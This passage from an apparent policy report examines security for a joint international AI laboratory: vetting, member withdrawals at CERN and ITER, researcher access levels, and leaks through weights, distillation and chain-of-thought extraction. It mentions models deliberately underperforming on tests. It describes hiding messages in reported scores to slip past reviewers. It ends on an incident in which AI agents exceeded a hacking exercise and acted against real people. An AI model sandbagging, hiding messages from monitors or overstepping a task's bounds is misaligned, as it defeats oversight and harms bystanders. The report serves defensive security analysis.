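| Agents caught, on average | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Agents admitted, on average | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one agent gets in | 36% | 10% |

The stricter process rejects 150 more innocent people and stops an average of 0.3 more agents, which is about 500 innocent people rejected for each extra agent stopped. A laboratory might accept that ratio when screening the few people with access to the weights of a very dangerous model, but the stricter process would make little sense for researchers who write statistical software.

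A ban on particular nationalities works well in this calculation only if the agents come from those countries. If 300 of the applicants were from a banned country and both agents were among them, the ban would stop both and refuse 298 innocent people. If one agent had another country's passport, as Fuchs did, the ban would miss that agent and refuse 299 innocent people. A hostile service that knew about the ban would also have a strong reason to recruit people the ban didn't cover.

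### Limits after entry

Since some agents will probably get in, the laboratory also needs to limit what each person can reach. Suppose it has 20 equally sensitive projects and gives each researcher access to one. An agent who gets in can then steal only a twentieth of the secrets. In the example, this cuts the expected loss by a factor of 20, while the stricter vetting cuts it by a factor of 4. Limiting access also doesn't require refusing anyone. The benefit shrinks if colleagues talk freely or if one project is much more valuable than the rest.

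Limiting researchers to the information they need for their own work slows research. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wanted its scientists to know only what their jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, held open discussions between groups because he thought they would solve problems faster. The discussions probably did speed up the work, but they also gave Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, more information to pass on. An AI laboratory would face the same conflict between speed and secrecy whenever a discovery about one model might help a team studying another. It could let teams share general findings freely while keeping weights, attack methods and transcripts within each project.

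Access should also expire. Under the Department of Energy's order, approvals for people from sensitive countries last at most two years. If a laboratory learns something important about a foreign researcher, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke their access. A rule like this might have prompted Urenco's partners to look at Khan again after India's nuclear test in 1974. The order also requires the employee responsible for a foreign researcher to understand the work, since someone who doesn't may not notice when the researcher asks for files they don't need.

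These rules would work better if they applied to everyone, including the host state's own citizens. Hall and Greenglass, who spied at Los Alamos, were American citizens, so a nationality test would not have stopped them. The laboratory should also keep a record of the files each researcher opens and the models they use. Fuchs spied for years before anyone identified him, and the record would at least help the members work out what an agent had taken.

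## What happens to people, equipment and knowledge when a member leaves?

A member country can withdraw from a joint laboratory, or the other members can expel it. They can also freeze cooperation but leave its membership intact, usually by turning away its researchers and starting no new projects with it. Withdrawals and freezes have happened several times. Expulsions are much harder to find, partly because some treaties don't allow them.

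### Two countries that left CERN over money

CERN's founding treaty let no member leave in the first seven years. It came into force on 29 September 1954, and Yugoslavia gave formal notice exactly seven years later. Yugoslavia had struggled to pay its yearly contributions, according to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*, and had warned the other members in May. A withdrawal normally takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. That would have kept Yugoslavia in until the end of 1962, but it left at the end of 1961, so the other members evidently didn't hold it to the extra year.

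Spain hesitated for longer. In 1966 it asked for a further 35% cut in its contribution, and CERN's finance committee refused (CERN's *Spain quits* quotes the minutes). Spain gave notice, then asked the Council to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it reported that it had found none, and its membership ended retroactively on 31 December 1968.

Spain returned in 1983, which CERN's *Member states* calls the "renaissance of high-energy physics in Spain". CERN is not a neutral judge of what Spain had missed, but Spain did choose to return. Serbia and Slovenia, which were both part of Yugoslavia, are also members. Slovenia joined in June 2025 after three decades of partnership (CERN, 2025).

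Neither departure created a security problem, because CERN published its results and had no secrets. The remaining members' main loss was money. CERN has since handled a similar difficulty more generously. Ukraine, an associate member, could not pay its full contribution after the Russian invasion of 2022. According to resolutions published by CERN, the Council waived half of Ukraine's contribution for 2022 and all of it from 2023 to 2025, and the member states covered the shortfall. In 2022 this cost them a total of only 500,000 Swiss francs.

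### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

CERN could end its cooperation with Russia without expelling a member, because Russia had never been one. Russia was an observer, and its institutes worked at CERN under a five-year cooperation agreement. Such agreements renew automatically for another five years unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). In 2023, the CERN Council decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse because Russia had invaded Ukraine with Belarus's help. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024, and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

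CERN's final break with Russia came 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks into the war. In June it tightened its policy, and CERN stopped issuing passes to people from Russian and Belarusian institutions. Those who already held passes could keep working until the agreement with Russia ran out, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024).

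The rules depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality. A Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay, while a colleague at a Moscow institute could not. CERN's spokesman said the break affected fewer than 500 people and that about 90 Russians had moved to other institutes (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*).

Many of the others had lived near CERN for years and stood to lose their visas. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that colleagues spent two and a half years helping them look for new employers. CERN gave priority to people essential to running the accelerator or the experiments and those who could not safely return. Some had signed statements against the Russian government.

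Authorship was also difficult, because a paper from one of CERN's large experiments may list thousands of scientists and their institutes. In spring 2023 the experiments decided to leave out the names of Russian institutes. Scientists who returned to those institutes would stay on the author lists for another year, as anyone who leaves CERN's experiments does. About 100 doctoral students also kept access to the data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

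The equipment Russia had already supplied stayed at CERN, including detector parts made from more than a million melted-down brass shell casings from an old Soviet navy stockpile. But CERN and its partners had to replace what Russia had still been due to provide. Physics Today puts this at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades.

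Knowledge of how to run the equipment was harder to replace than the money. Russian teams had helped design, build and operate ATLAS, one of the main detectors, and had to teach other teams to take over their tasks. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought this had mostly succeeded but science might suffer in a few cases.

The long notice made this handover possible. In a laboratory with secrets, the same 33 months would be far more dangerous, because a departing country's researchers would have time to copy whatever they could reach.

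### The exception for Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, has its own agreement with CERN. JINR is an international organisation that the Soviet Union and its allies founded in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN. Several hundred of the scientists who worked at CERN before Russia's invasion of Ukraine came from JINR.

CERN's agreement with JINR was due to expire in January 2025, so CERN's Council had to decide in mid-2024 whether to give notice. Ending the agreement required a two-thirds majority. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it, but many countries abstained and the proposal failed. The abstentions had the same effect as votes to continue, and the agreement renewed automatically.

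CERN kept the restrictions of March 2022 in place. Existing work with JINR continues, but the two organisations start no new joint projects, and only JINR scientists who were already involved can take part. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) reports that in November 2025, 244 JINR researchers and family members still had access to CERN's sites, and another 80 researchers could use its computers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the CERN spokesman's description of the remaining relations as symbolic. CERN's agreement with JINR now runs until January 2030.

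Tetiana Hryn'ova is a Ukrainian physicist who works on ATLAS and has campaigned for CERN to cut these ties. She found that Ukraine or Western governments had sanctioned at least 80 of JINR's 212 Russian partners. JINR also provides computing support to enterprises in Dubna, including Raduga, a missile design bureau. In one project from 2014, JINR tested electronic modules in particle beams at CERN and also at Raduga, where a military representative supervised. Ukraine sanctioned JINR itself in August 2025.

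Most of this evidence concerns connections and opportunities. Hryn'ova doesn't trace a particular piece of knowledge from CERN into a weapon, which would be very difficult to do from outside. But her case does show a weakness in CERN's approach, which is that the same city, and sometimes the same scientists, can be inside or outside the rules depending on which institution signs the agreement.

Supporters of the exception value it as a channel to Russian science. Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found a group that opposes the boycott, told Physics Today that keeping that channel open was positive. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow for the US government, disagreed, arguing that relations could resume after the war and that JINR deserved a boycott if its scientists were discussing with President Putin how to help the war effort. Sasha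 Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who works in Hamburg, worried about students, saying that young Russians who can't work at CERN may go to China or use their skills for Russia's military.

His last point applies to AI. A government that cuts off a rival's researchers stops teaching them new things, but it also gives up some influence over how they use what they already know.

The Czech Republic, Poland and Moldova have left the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). JINR suspended North Korea's membership in 2015 because of UN sanctions, and Slovakia's participation has been suspended since 2023 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Apart from Russia, only three of the founding countries remain active. JINR has survived these losses because Russia, the host state, provides more than 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff are Russian. The buildings and machines are in Dubna, so Russia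 can continue without its partners, and partners that leave take home little more than their experience.

### ITER, where nobody can expel Russia

The United States was the first country to leave ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. It had been designing the reactor with the European Union, Japan and Russia since 1992, under an agreement that did not oblige anyone to build it. By 1998 the estimated cost was about $10 billion, and Congress had cut the fusion budget and doubted the reactor would ever be built. Congress stopped the funding, and the United States had left by 1999. The joint design office in San Diego closed, and the remaining partners redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much.

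In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the negotiations. The project was now cheaper, and others had kept it going while the United States contributed little to the redesign. American scientists had kept everything they learned in the 1990s.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) makes leaving much more expensive. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, until October 2017. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor. Leaving therefore saves a member little beyond future running costs.

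These debts would be hard to collect from a government that refused to pay. Under the treaty, disputes go to consultation and then mediation, with arbitration only if both sides consent. Members also deliver much of their contribution as custom-made parts, such as magnets, and nobody could force a former member to finish them.

Euratom, which counts as ITER's host, can't withdraw. European countries take part through Euratom rather than as members in their own right, so ITER's exit rules didn't apply when Britain left Euratom along with the EU in January 2020. Britain's place in ITER ended after a transition period, and any money still owed was a matter between Britain and the EU. In September 2023 the British government decided not to rejoin, and announced up to £650 million for a national fusion programme instead.

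Switzerland, which also took part through Euratom, chose instead to return after its own interruption. On 1 January 2026 it regained full membership of Fusion for Energy, the EU body that supplies Europe's share of the reactor (E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026)).

Russia is a full member of ITER, and the treaty has no article on expulsion. Adding one would require an amendment ratified by every party, including Russia. The other members could in theory stop cooperating with Russia without expelling it, but ITER needs the parts Russia makes. These include one of the giant ring-shaped magnets, panels for the reactor's inner wall, and gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with microwaves (ITER, 2026).

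As a result, ITER has closer relations with Russia than almost any other Western laboratory does. In June 2026 ITER's director-general signed an agreement in Saint Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre. The agreement covers joint research, information exchange, training for young scientists and joint supervision of doctoral students, according to ITER (2026). In July Russia's science minister toured the ITER site in France with a delegation of 20 that included the director of JINR.

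Critics see this as a loophole in the sanctions. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis, objects that Russia has kept its status and even strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma for Brussels, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian expertise and technology. The exception does benefit Russia, but removing Russia would further delay a reactor that is already many years late, and that would hurt the other members most.

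### A frozen shareholder at European XFEL

Russia's large financial contribution did not protect its researchers at European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg that opened in 2017. XFEL is a company under German law, and the participating countries hold shares through their research institutions. Russia paid about 27% of the construction cost, more than any country except Germany. Russia's shareholder is the Kurchatov Institute, ITER's new partner.

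In March 2022 XFEL suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions but did not cancel Russia's shares, so Russia remained a part-owner of a laser that its institutes could no longer use.

The contrast with ITER comes mainly from what Russia still had to deliver, and has little to do with how much each project owed it. Russia had already delivered its share of XFEL, and the laser worked, so the other countries could run it without Russian help as long as they found the money. At ITER, Russia still had parts to deliver. A member's bargaining power seems to depend less on what it has paid than on what the others still need from it, which is a concern for any small country that expects a large early payment to guarantee its access.

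### When Congress ended nuclear sharing with Britain

A government can also end cooperation by changing its own law, whatever it has promised its partners. British scientists worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos under a secret agreement that Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed at Quebec in 1943. In 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, made this illegal. It created a category of secret nuclear information called "restricted data" and barred officials from sharing it with any foreign country, including Britain. President Truman signed the act in August, less than a year after the war ended. Most of the politicians who voted for it did not know about the wartime promises, which had never come before Congress as a treaty.

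Britain had no right to the American plants or the documents in them, but its scientists remembered a great deal. In January 1947 ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The physicist William Penney, a Los Alamos veteran, led the work, and other veterans, including the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, wrote down what they knew. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, and the design closely followed the plutonium bomb the British had helped develop in America.

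What the British scientists could remember depended on what the Americans had let them see. They knew the physics of the bomb well, but the Americans had largely kept them away from the reactors that made plutonium. Britain had to work out much of that engineering for itself, which is one reason the project took almost six years. The wartime restrictions on access therefore slowed Britain more than the Act's ban could have slowed work on the parts its scientists already knew.

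The two countries resumed extensive nuclear sharing under a 1958 agreement, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. By then the United States had little to gain by withholding basic secrets from Britain, and could learn something from British work. Both countries had lost time and money because of the break, and it had not stopped Britain from building a bomb.

Roosevelt's promise did not bind Congress. If a joint AI laboratory relied on a president's assurance of access to American models, Congress could end that access with one vote. A treaty that Congress had approved would be harder, though not impossible, to override.

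### What the exit clauses require

CERN's and ITER's formal rules differ most on money and unwanted partners. CERN also has separate terms for countries that cooperate without being members, as Russia did.

| | CERN member | CERN cooperation agreement | ITER member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | Seven years after the treaty took effect | End of any five-year term | Ten years after the treaty took effect; never for the host |
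| Notice | Until the end of the following financial year | At least six months before the term ends | Until the end of the following financial year |
| Payments after leaving | None specified | None in Russia's case | Full share of construction, and of dismantling if the reactor is operating |
| Removal by the others | Two-thirds vote, if the member breaks its obligations | Refusal to renew | No procedure |
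| Equipment | Stays with CERN | Stays with the experiments | Stays at the site; France eventually takes it over |
| Results | Public | Public | Licences continue after withdrawal |

CERN's notice period ranges from about one to two years, depending on when in the financial year a member gives notice. The financial year ends on 31 December, so a member that gave notice on 31 December 2026 would leave one year later, while a member that gave notice the next day would have to stay for two years.

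CERN can require a minimum period of participation in a particular programme, which gives it some protection against departures when it starts building an expensive machine. A member loses its vote, a milder penalty than expulsion, if its arrears exceed its contributions for the current and previous years combined, although the Council can make an exception if the reason for nonpayment is beyond the country's control. These rules are in the 1971 edition of the Convention, which CERN's Council publishes on its website. The Convention contains no promise of a refund for departing members, and if CERN closed, only the countries that were still members would share what was left.

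CERN can expel a member only for failing to meet its obligations under the treaty, which mostly concern money and cooperation with the laboratory. Invading a neighbour would not obviously breach them. If Russia had been a full member in 2022, the Council might have had to argue about what the treaty meant, or freeze cooperation without a clear legal basis.

An AI laboratory needs an expulsion rule, although ITER has none, because a member that turned hostile would otherwise still be entitled to new secrets. ITER's approach has some advantages. Members invest more readily in a project when a hostile majority can't throw them out, and China and India would probably have been reluctant to join if they could be expelled. The drafters may also have thought expulsion pointless, since the project needs parts from every member.

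### Memory and copyable files

None of these rules can make a departing member forget what it has learned. A treaty can end its scientists' access on a set date and forbid its government to use that knowledge. ITER's treaty, for instance, keeps confidentiality duties in force after a member withdraws. But to enforce such duties, someone would have to discover a violation, and the former member would have to accept a ruling. A country that has left also has less to fear from its former partners, because they can no longer threaten to expel it.

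People who leave can remember only part of the laboratory's work, which helps the members who stay. They forget details, and they know only the parts they worked on. Even with veterans of Los Alamos, Britain needed years to reproduce the atomic bomb it had seen working in 1945.

A file has none of these limits. The weights of a model with a trillion learned numbers, each stored in two bytes, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A departing member that has a copy can run the model the next day exactly as it ran before, without help from the people who built it.

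CERN's data are also files, but their size makes them harder to copy. The Large Hadron Collider has produced hundreds of petabytes, and even 100 petabytes is 50,000 times the size of the model in this example. No doctoral student could take that much data home, so CERN could end the students' access by closing their accounts. It also had little reason to mind if they kept some of the data. If a laboratory has given out copies of a model, closing accounts does not remove those copies.

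The effect of a freeze also depends on whether members hold their own copies of a model. XFEL could shut out Russian institutes overnight because the laser was in Germany. A freeze would work equally well on a model that researchers could use only on the laboratory's own computers. If each member held a copy, a frozen member would get no new models or findings but could keep using everything it already had, including for purposes the other members had forbidden.

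A copied model loses value as newer ones overtake it, and it doesn't contain the skill needed to train its successor. Researchers have that skill, and they also know how to test a model or draw out its hidden abilities, which may remain useful knowledge for several generations of models. A departing member with the file but no experienced staff could do harm immediately, but would gradually fall behind. If it had experienced staff but no file, it would start more slowly, as Britain did in 1947, and might catch up.

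## Can researchers study a model without being able to copy it?

If a joint laboratory kept every model on its own computers, departing members would have no copies to take with them. But some safety research requires much deeper access to a model than other research does, and deeper access gives a dishonest researcher more to steal.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a model solves only 5 of 50 hacking exercises, and researchers suspect it could solve more. With black-box access, they can reword the exercises, supply tools and try again. Testers find many dangerous abilities this way, and the owner reveals little about the model. But nobody can try every input, and according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Researchers learn more if they can also read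 the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may show that the model understood an exercise and chose not to solve it.

At the next level, the owner turns the safeguards off. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. A tester who has a version without either safeguard can tell a refusal from a failure. If the score rises from 5 to 25, the model had probably been refusing about 20 exercises that it could solve. However, a model that was deliberately underperforming might continue to do so. This version is also dangerous even if it never leaves the building, because a dishonest tester could ask it for help with a real cyberattack.

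Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples that the tester chooses. A few solved exercises may bring out an ability that no instruction could, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. Fine-tuning shows that an ability was hidden, but not how the model hid it. Testers at this level may also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, so they can measure how likely a rare behaviour is without waiting for it to appear. These probabilities can also reveal the model's size and parts of its design.

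Researchers who want to know how a model produces its answers need white-box access, which lets them read the model's internal activity. They can look for patterns that accompany lying and change those patterns to see whether the model shows an ability it had seemed to lack. Much interpretability research is impossible without this access. The weights can stay on the owner's machines while researchers send instructions through an interface and receive measurements. With enough measurements, an expert might reconstruct some of the weights, so the owner has to limit what the interface returns.

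Researchers who hold a model's weights gain more in independence than in new kinds of measurement. They can keep one version for years, repeat old experiments and make changes that the company would never approve. But they can't tell from the weights alone where a behaviour came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which a laboratory could lack even if it held the weights. Possession is also the only level of access that the owner can't revoke. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

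Most safety research on frontier models could therefore be done without a copy of the model, and the rest could use older open-weight models. Outside testers today are far from having deep access, with or without a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that they often have only black-box access, and that the developer decides whether they get even that.

### What can get out

Theft of the weights is the most damaging leak, but the size of the file gives some protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, notes that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that it is hard to move them out unnoticed.

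Neither obstacle applies to technical secrets. A visiting researcher may learn that a company trains its models in an unusual order, or that an expensive step turned out to be unnecessary, and either fact can be passed on in a sentence. Testers who work for several AI companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

A thief with only black-box access can also copy a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. Distillation doesn't copy the safeguards, because the developer's classifiers stay on the developer's computers and the new model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its makers train it to.

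Transcripts can leak as well, and some companies buy them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that offer access to its Claude models in countries where Anthropic doesn't, save their customers' conversations with the models, and sell the records to AI companies. A staff member at a joint laboratory who copied a folder of transcripts might be able to sell it.

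### Keeping the model inside

The simplest protection is a supervised room. Researchers leave their phones outside, work on the laboratory's terminals with accounts that expire, and take out only what a supervisor has checked. Other industries use such rooms for confidential documents. The rooms make it harder to remove files, but researchers can still remember what they saw, and they have to travel there to work.

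Remote execution lets researchers stay at home. It could work like this:

1. A researcher writes an analysis program and tries it on a small open-weight model.
2. Security staff read the program to check that it does only what the researcher describes.
3. The laboratory runs it on the machine that holds the protected model, which the researcher can't connect to.
4. A reviewer inspects the results and sends them on.

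Reviewing each remote experiment slows research. Interpretability researchers might want to make dozens of small changes in a day, each prompted by the result of the last. If every review takes a day, they can make only five attempts in a working week. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a week or less. A laboratory that adopted remote execution would need to get models earlier or keep them longer.

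Reviewers can also approve two programs that are harmless separately but reveal sensitive information when their results are combined. Suppose one program returns the average of the first 1,000 weights in a file and another returns the average of the first 999. Each average reveals almost nothing, but anyone with both can calculate the thousandth weight. To prevent this, reviewers would have to keep track of every result already given to a researcher and to anyone who might share results with them.

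Special hardware could reduce the need for trust. An ordinary computer can store an encrypted file but must decrypt it to use it, and an administrator could then read it from memory. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that decrypts data only within itself. The chip also issues a signed statement of which software it is running, so both sides can check the software before sending anything. A company could then send encrypted weights, the laboratory could send encrypted exercises, and the enclave would release only the agreed scores. Like the information barriers that weapons inspectors developed, this works only if both sides trust the device.

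Current chips don't fully justify that trust. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how to protect AI data centres from the most capable states, and its chapter *Security Architecture* lists gaps in the AI chips on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate general-purpose processor to isolate their memory. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. This is a serious problem for a joint laboratory, because the host state could send engineers into the building with whatever tools they liked. The software tools still struggle with very large computations, and some require every party to be online at once.

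Finally, the laboratory can control what leaves by capping the amount of data, having people read it, and installing data diodes, which let information travel along a cable in only one direction. With a diode on the incoming line, researchers could send exercises in without creating a path for the weights to leave. The results could come out on a separate low-bandwidth line that is closely monitored.

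Close monitoring is much harder inside the data centre. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, cautions that monitoring methods suited to an office network may not cope with the volume of data in AI computing. Managers may also hesitate to stop machines on suspicion alone, because idle AI chips are expensive. Human reviewers, too, can miss messages hidden in results. A researcher could agree with an accomplice that the last digit of every reported score carries part of a message, and a reviewer would see only a table of scores.

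### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists compare whole facilities on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale ranks facilities by the attackers they could probably stop.

| Security level | Strongest attacker the facility could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional who is looking for easy targets |
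| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation |
| 5 | A leading intelligence service on a top-priority operation |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report by Nevo and colleagues, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Nevo and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

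The step up to level 5 is very large. Thiergart and colleagues' chapter *Threat Model* describes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on it. The chapter says only that a level 5 facility "could plausibly thwart" such an attack.

AI companies were far from that in 2025. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Companies don't publish their levels, so outsiders can do little better than guess, and this guess is now old. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national American programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He described it partly as a way to keep the option open in case the United States needs it.

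RAND now thinks engineers could already build at least one kind of level 5 facility with proven technology. The design in its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) divides the system into strictly separated parts and links them with data diodes. This is consistent with the list of gaps in commercial chips, because a design can rely on separation where the chips fall short. The proposed centres are for running finished models, so black-box testing would fit fairly easily. But researchers who fine-tune a model or read its internal activity need more routes into the system and far more detailed results, and every addition weakens the separation.

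The scale also assumes that the attackers are outsiders or rogue employees and that the facility's owners are defending against them. But a joint laboratory's members might include governments with some of the world's most capable intelligence services. These governments would help choose the staff, approve the building plans and read the security audits. That access might let their intelligence services get past security that would otherwise stop them.

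### The 2026 distillation accusations

The best evidence on leaks through outputs comes from AI companies that believe they are victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. In June, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic published larger figures and accused seven companies.

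| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
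| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The September figures cover different periods, and Alibaba's figure overlaps with the June accusation, so adding them up would be misleading. Better detection may also explain some of the apparent growth.

The accused companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic shows users only a summary of the chain of thought because the full version is better training material. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign around the few that worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and saved its answers, while the customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

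The US government has backed the accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies on 8 September, including StepFun, which wasn't on Anthropic's list. The agencies said that since 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI had warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek by February, according to GMA News, but it was slower to accuse Moonshot. In the summer, OpenAI's president would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled its models (The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

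China's government denies the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July, a spokesperson said that they lacked any evidence, that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba didn't answer the state-run Global Times in June, but *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic's list of accused companies included SenseTime.

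Distillation is common and often legitimate, as some of these replies say, but that doesn't excuse fake accounts and stolen payment cards. The claim that there is no evidence was easier to defend in July than after September, when Anthropic described the methods company by company. Outsiders still can't examine the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and cites distillation as an argument for chip export controls.

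It is less clear how much ability the exchanges transferred, because the counts measure only traffic. According to a US government cable quoted by GMA News, distilled models can look comparable to the original "on select benchmarks" but don't match its full performance. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation brought large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that hardly touched on those subjects. If so, a laboratory can't prevent this kind of leak just by removing the dangerous transcripts.

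Anthropic's defences would not work well in a joint laboratory. Anthropic looks for fake identities, thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill, and attempts to obtain the full chain of thought. The laboratory's researchers would have real identities. They would run the same test thousands of times, as careful testers do, and ask for the full chain of thought because it helps them see whether a model is hiding something. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day per account at its peak, and one honest researcher with a large test set could easily exceed that.

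Limiting the number of users seems to help. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the public. If someone tried to copy a model at a laboratory with a few hundred vetted users, the laboratory would at least know which people to investigate.

### Ten megabytes a day

Some arithmetic shows which leaks a cap on outgoing data can stop. Suppose a laboratory lets 10 megabytes leave each day, and a hostile researcher uses the whole allowance. The model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. The researcher also wants a thousand samples of the model's reasoning, each 5,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token.

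| What the researcher wants | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000,000,000,000 bytes (1 terabyte) | 100,000 days, or about 274 years |
| A thousand reasoning samples | 1,000 × 5,000 × 4 = 20,000,000 bytes (20 megabytes) | 2 days |

The cap makes it practically impossible to steal the weights if it applies to the whole laboratory. If each person had a separate allowance, 100 accomplices could remove the file in under three years. The cap does almost nothing to prevent theft of the reasoning samples.

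A thousand samples of one model's reasoning can be enough to improve another model, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025). They selected 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from a set of 59,000, paired each with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on the result. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the team also made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 samples brought little further gain. A thief inside a laboratory could therefore select the best samples there and take out only those.

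The result has limits. The open-weight model was already good at mathematics, so the samples probably taught it mostly to use what it already knew. Improving a model across programming, research and long tasks seems to take far more data, given that Alibaba used 151 million exchanges. If each exchange were as long as the samples in the example, together they would come to about 3 terabytes, which would take more than 800 years to send out under the cap. So a cap can stop theft of the weights and industrial-scale distillation, but it can't stop a small, well-chosen set of samples from getting out.

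The cap would also slow down honest researchers. If an AI agent produces a million tokens during a long hacking exercise, the transcript takes up 4 megabytes. Exporting the transcripts of all 50 exercises would take 20 days. The laboratory could instead let researchers analyse transcripts on site and export only their results. A table of 50 scores takes up less than a kilobyte, and a report of a few pages takes up not much more. Reviewers could read that amount carefully and would catch most copied reasoning, but they would still have to judge whether the findings themselves were safe to share.

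### Containing the model

As well as guarding the model, a host has to protect people from it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and the developers' classifiers were off. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

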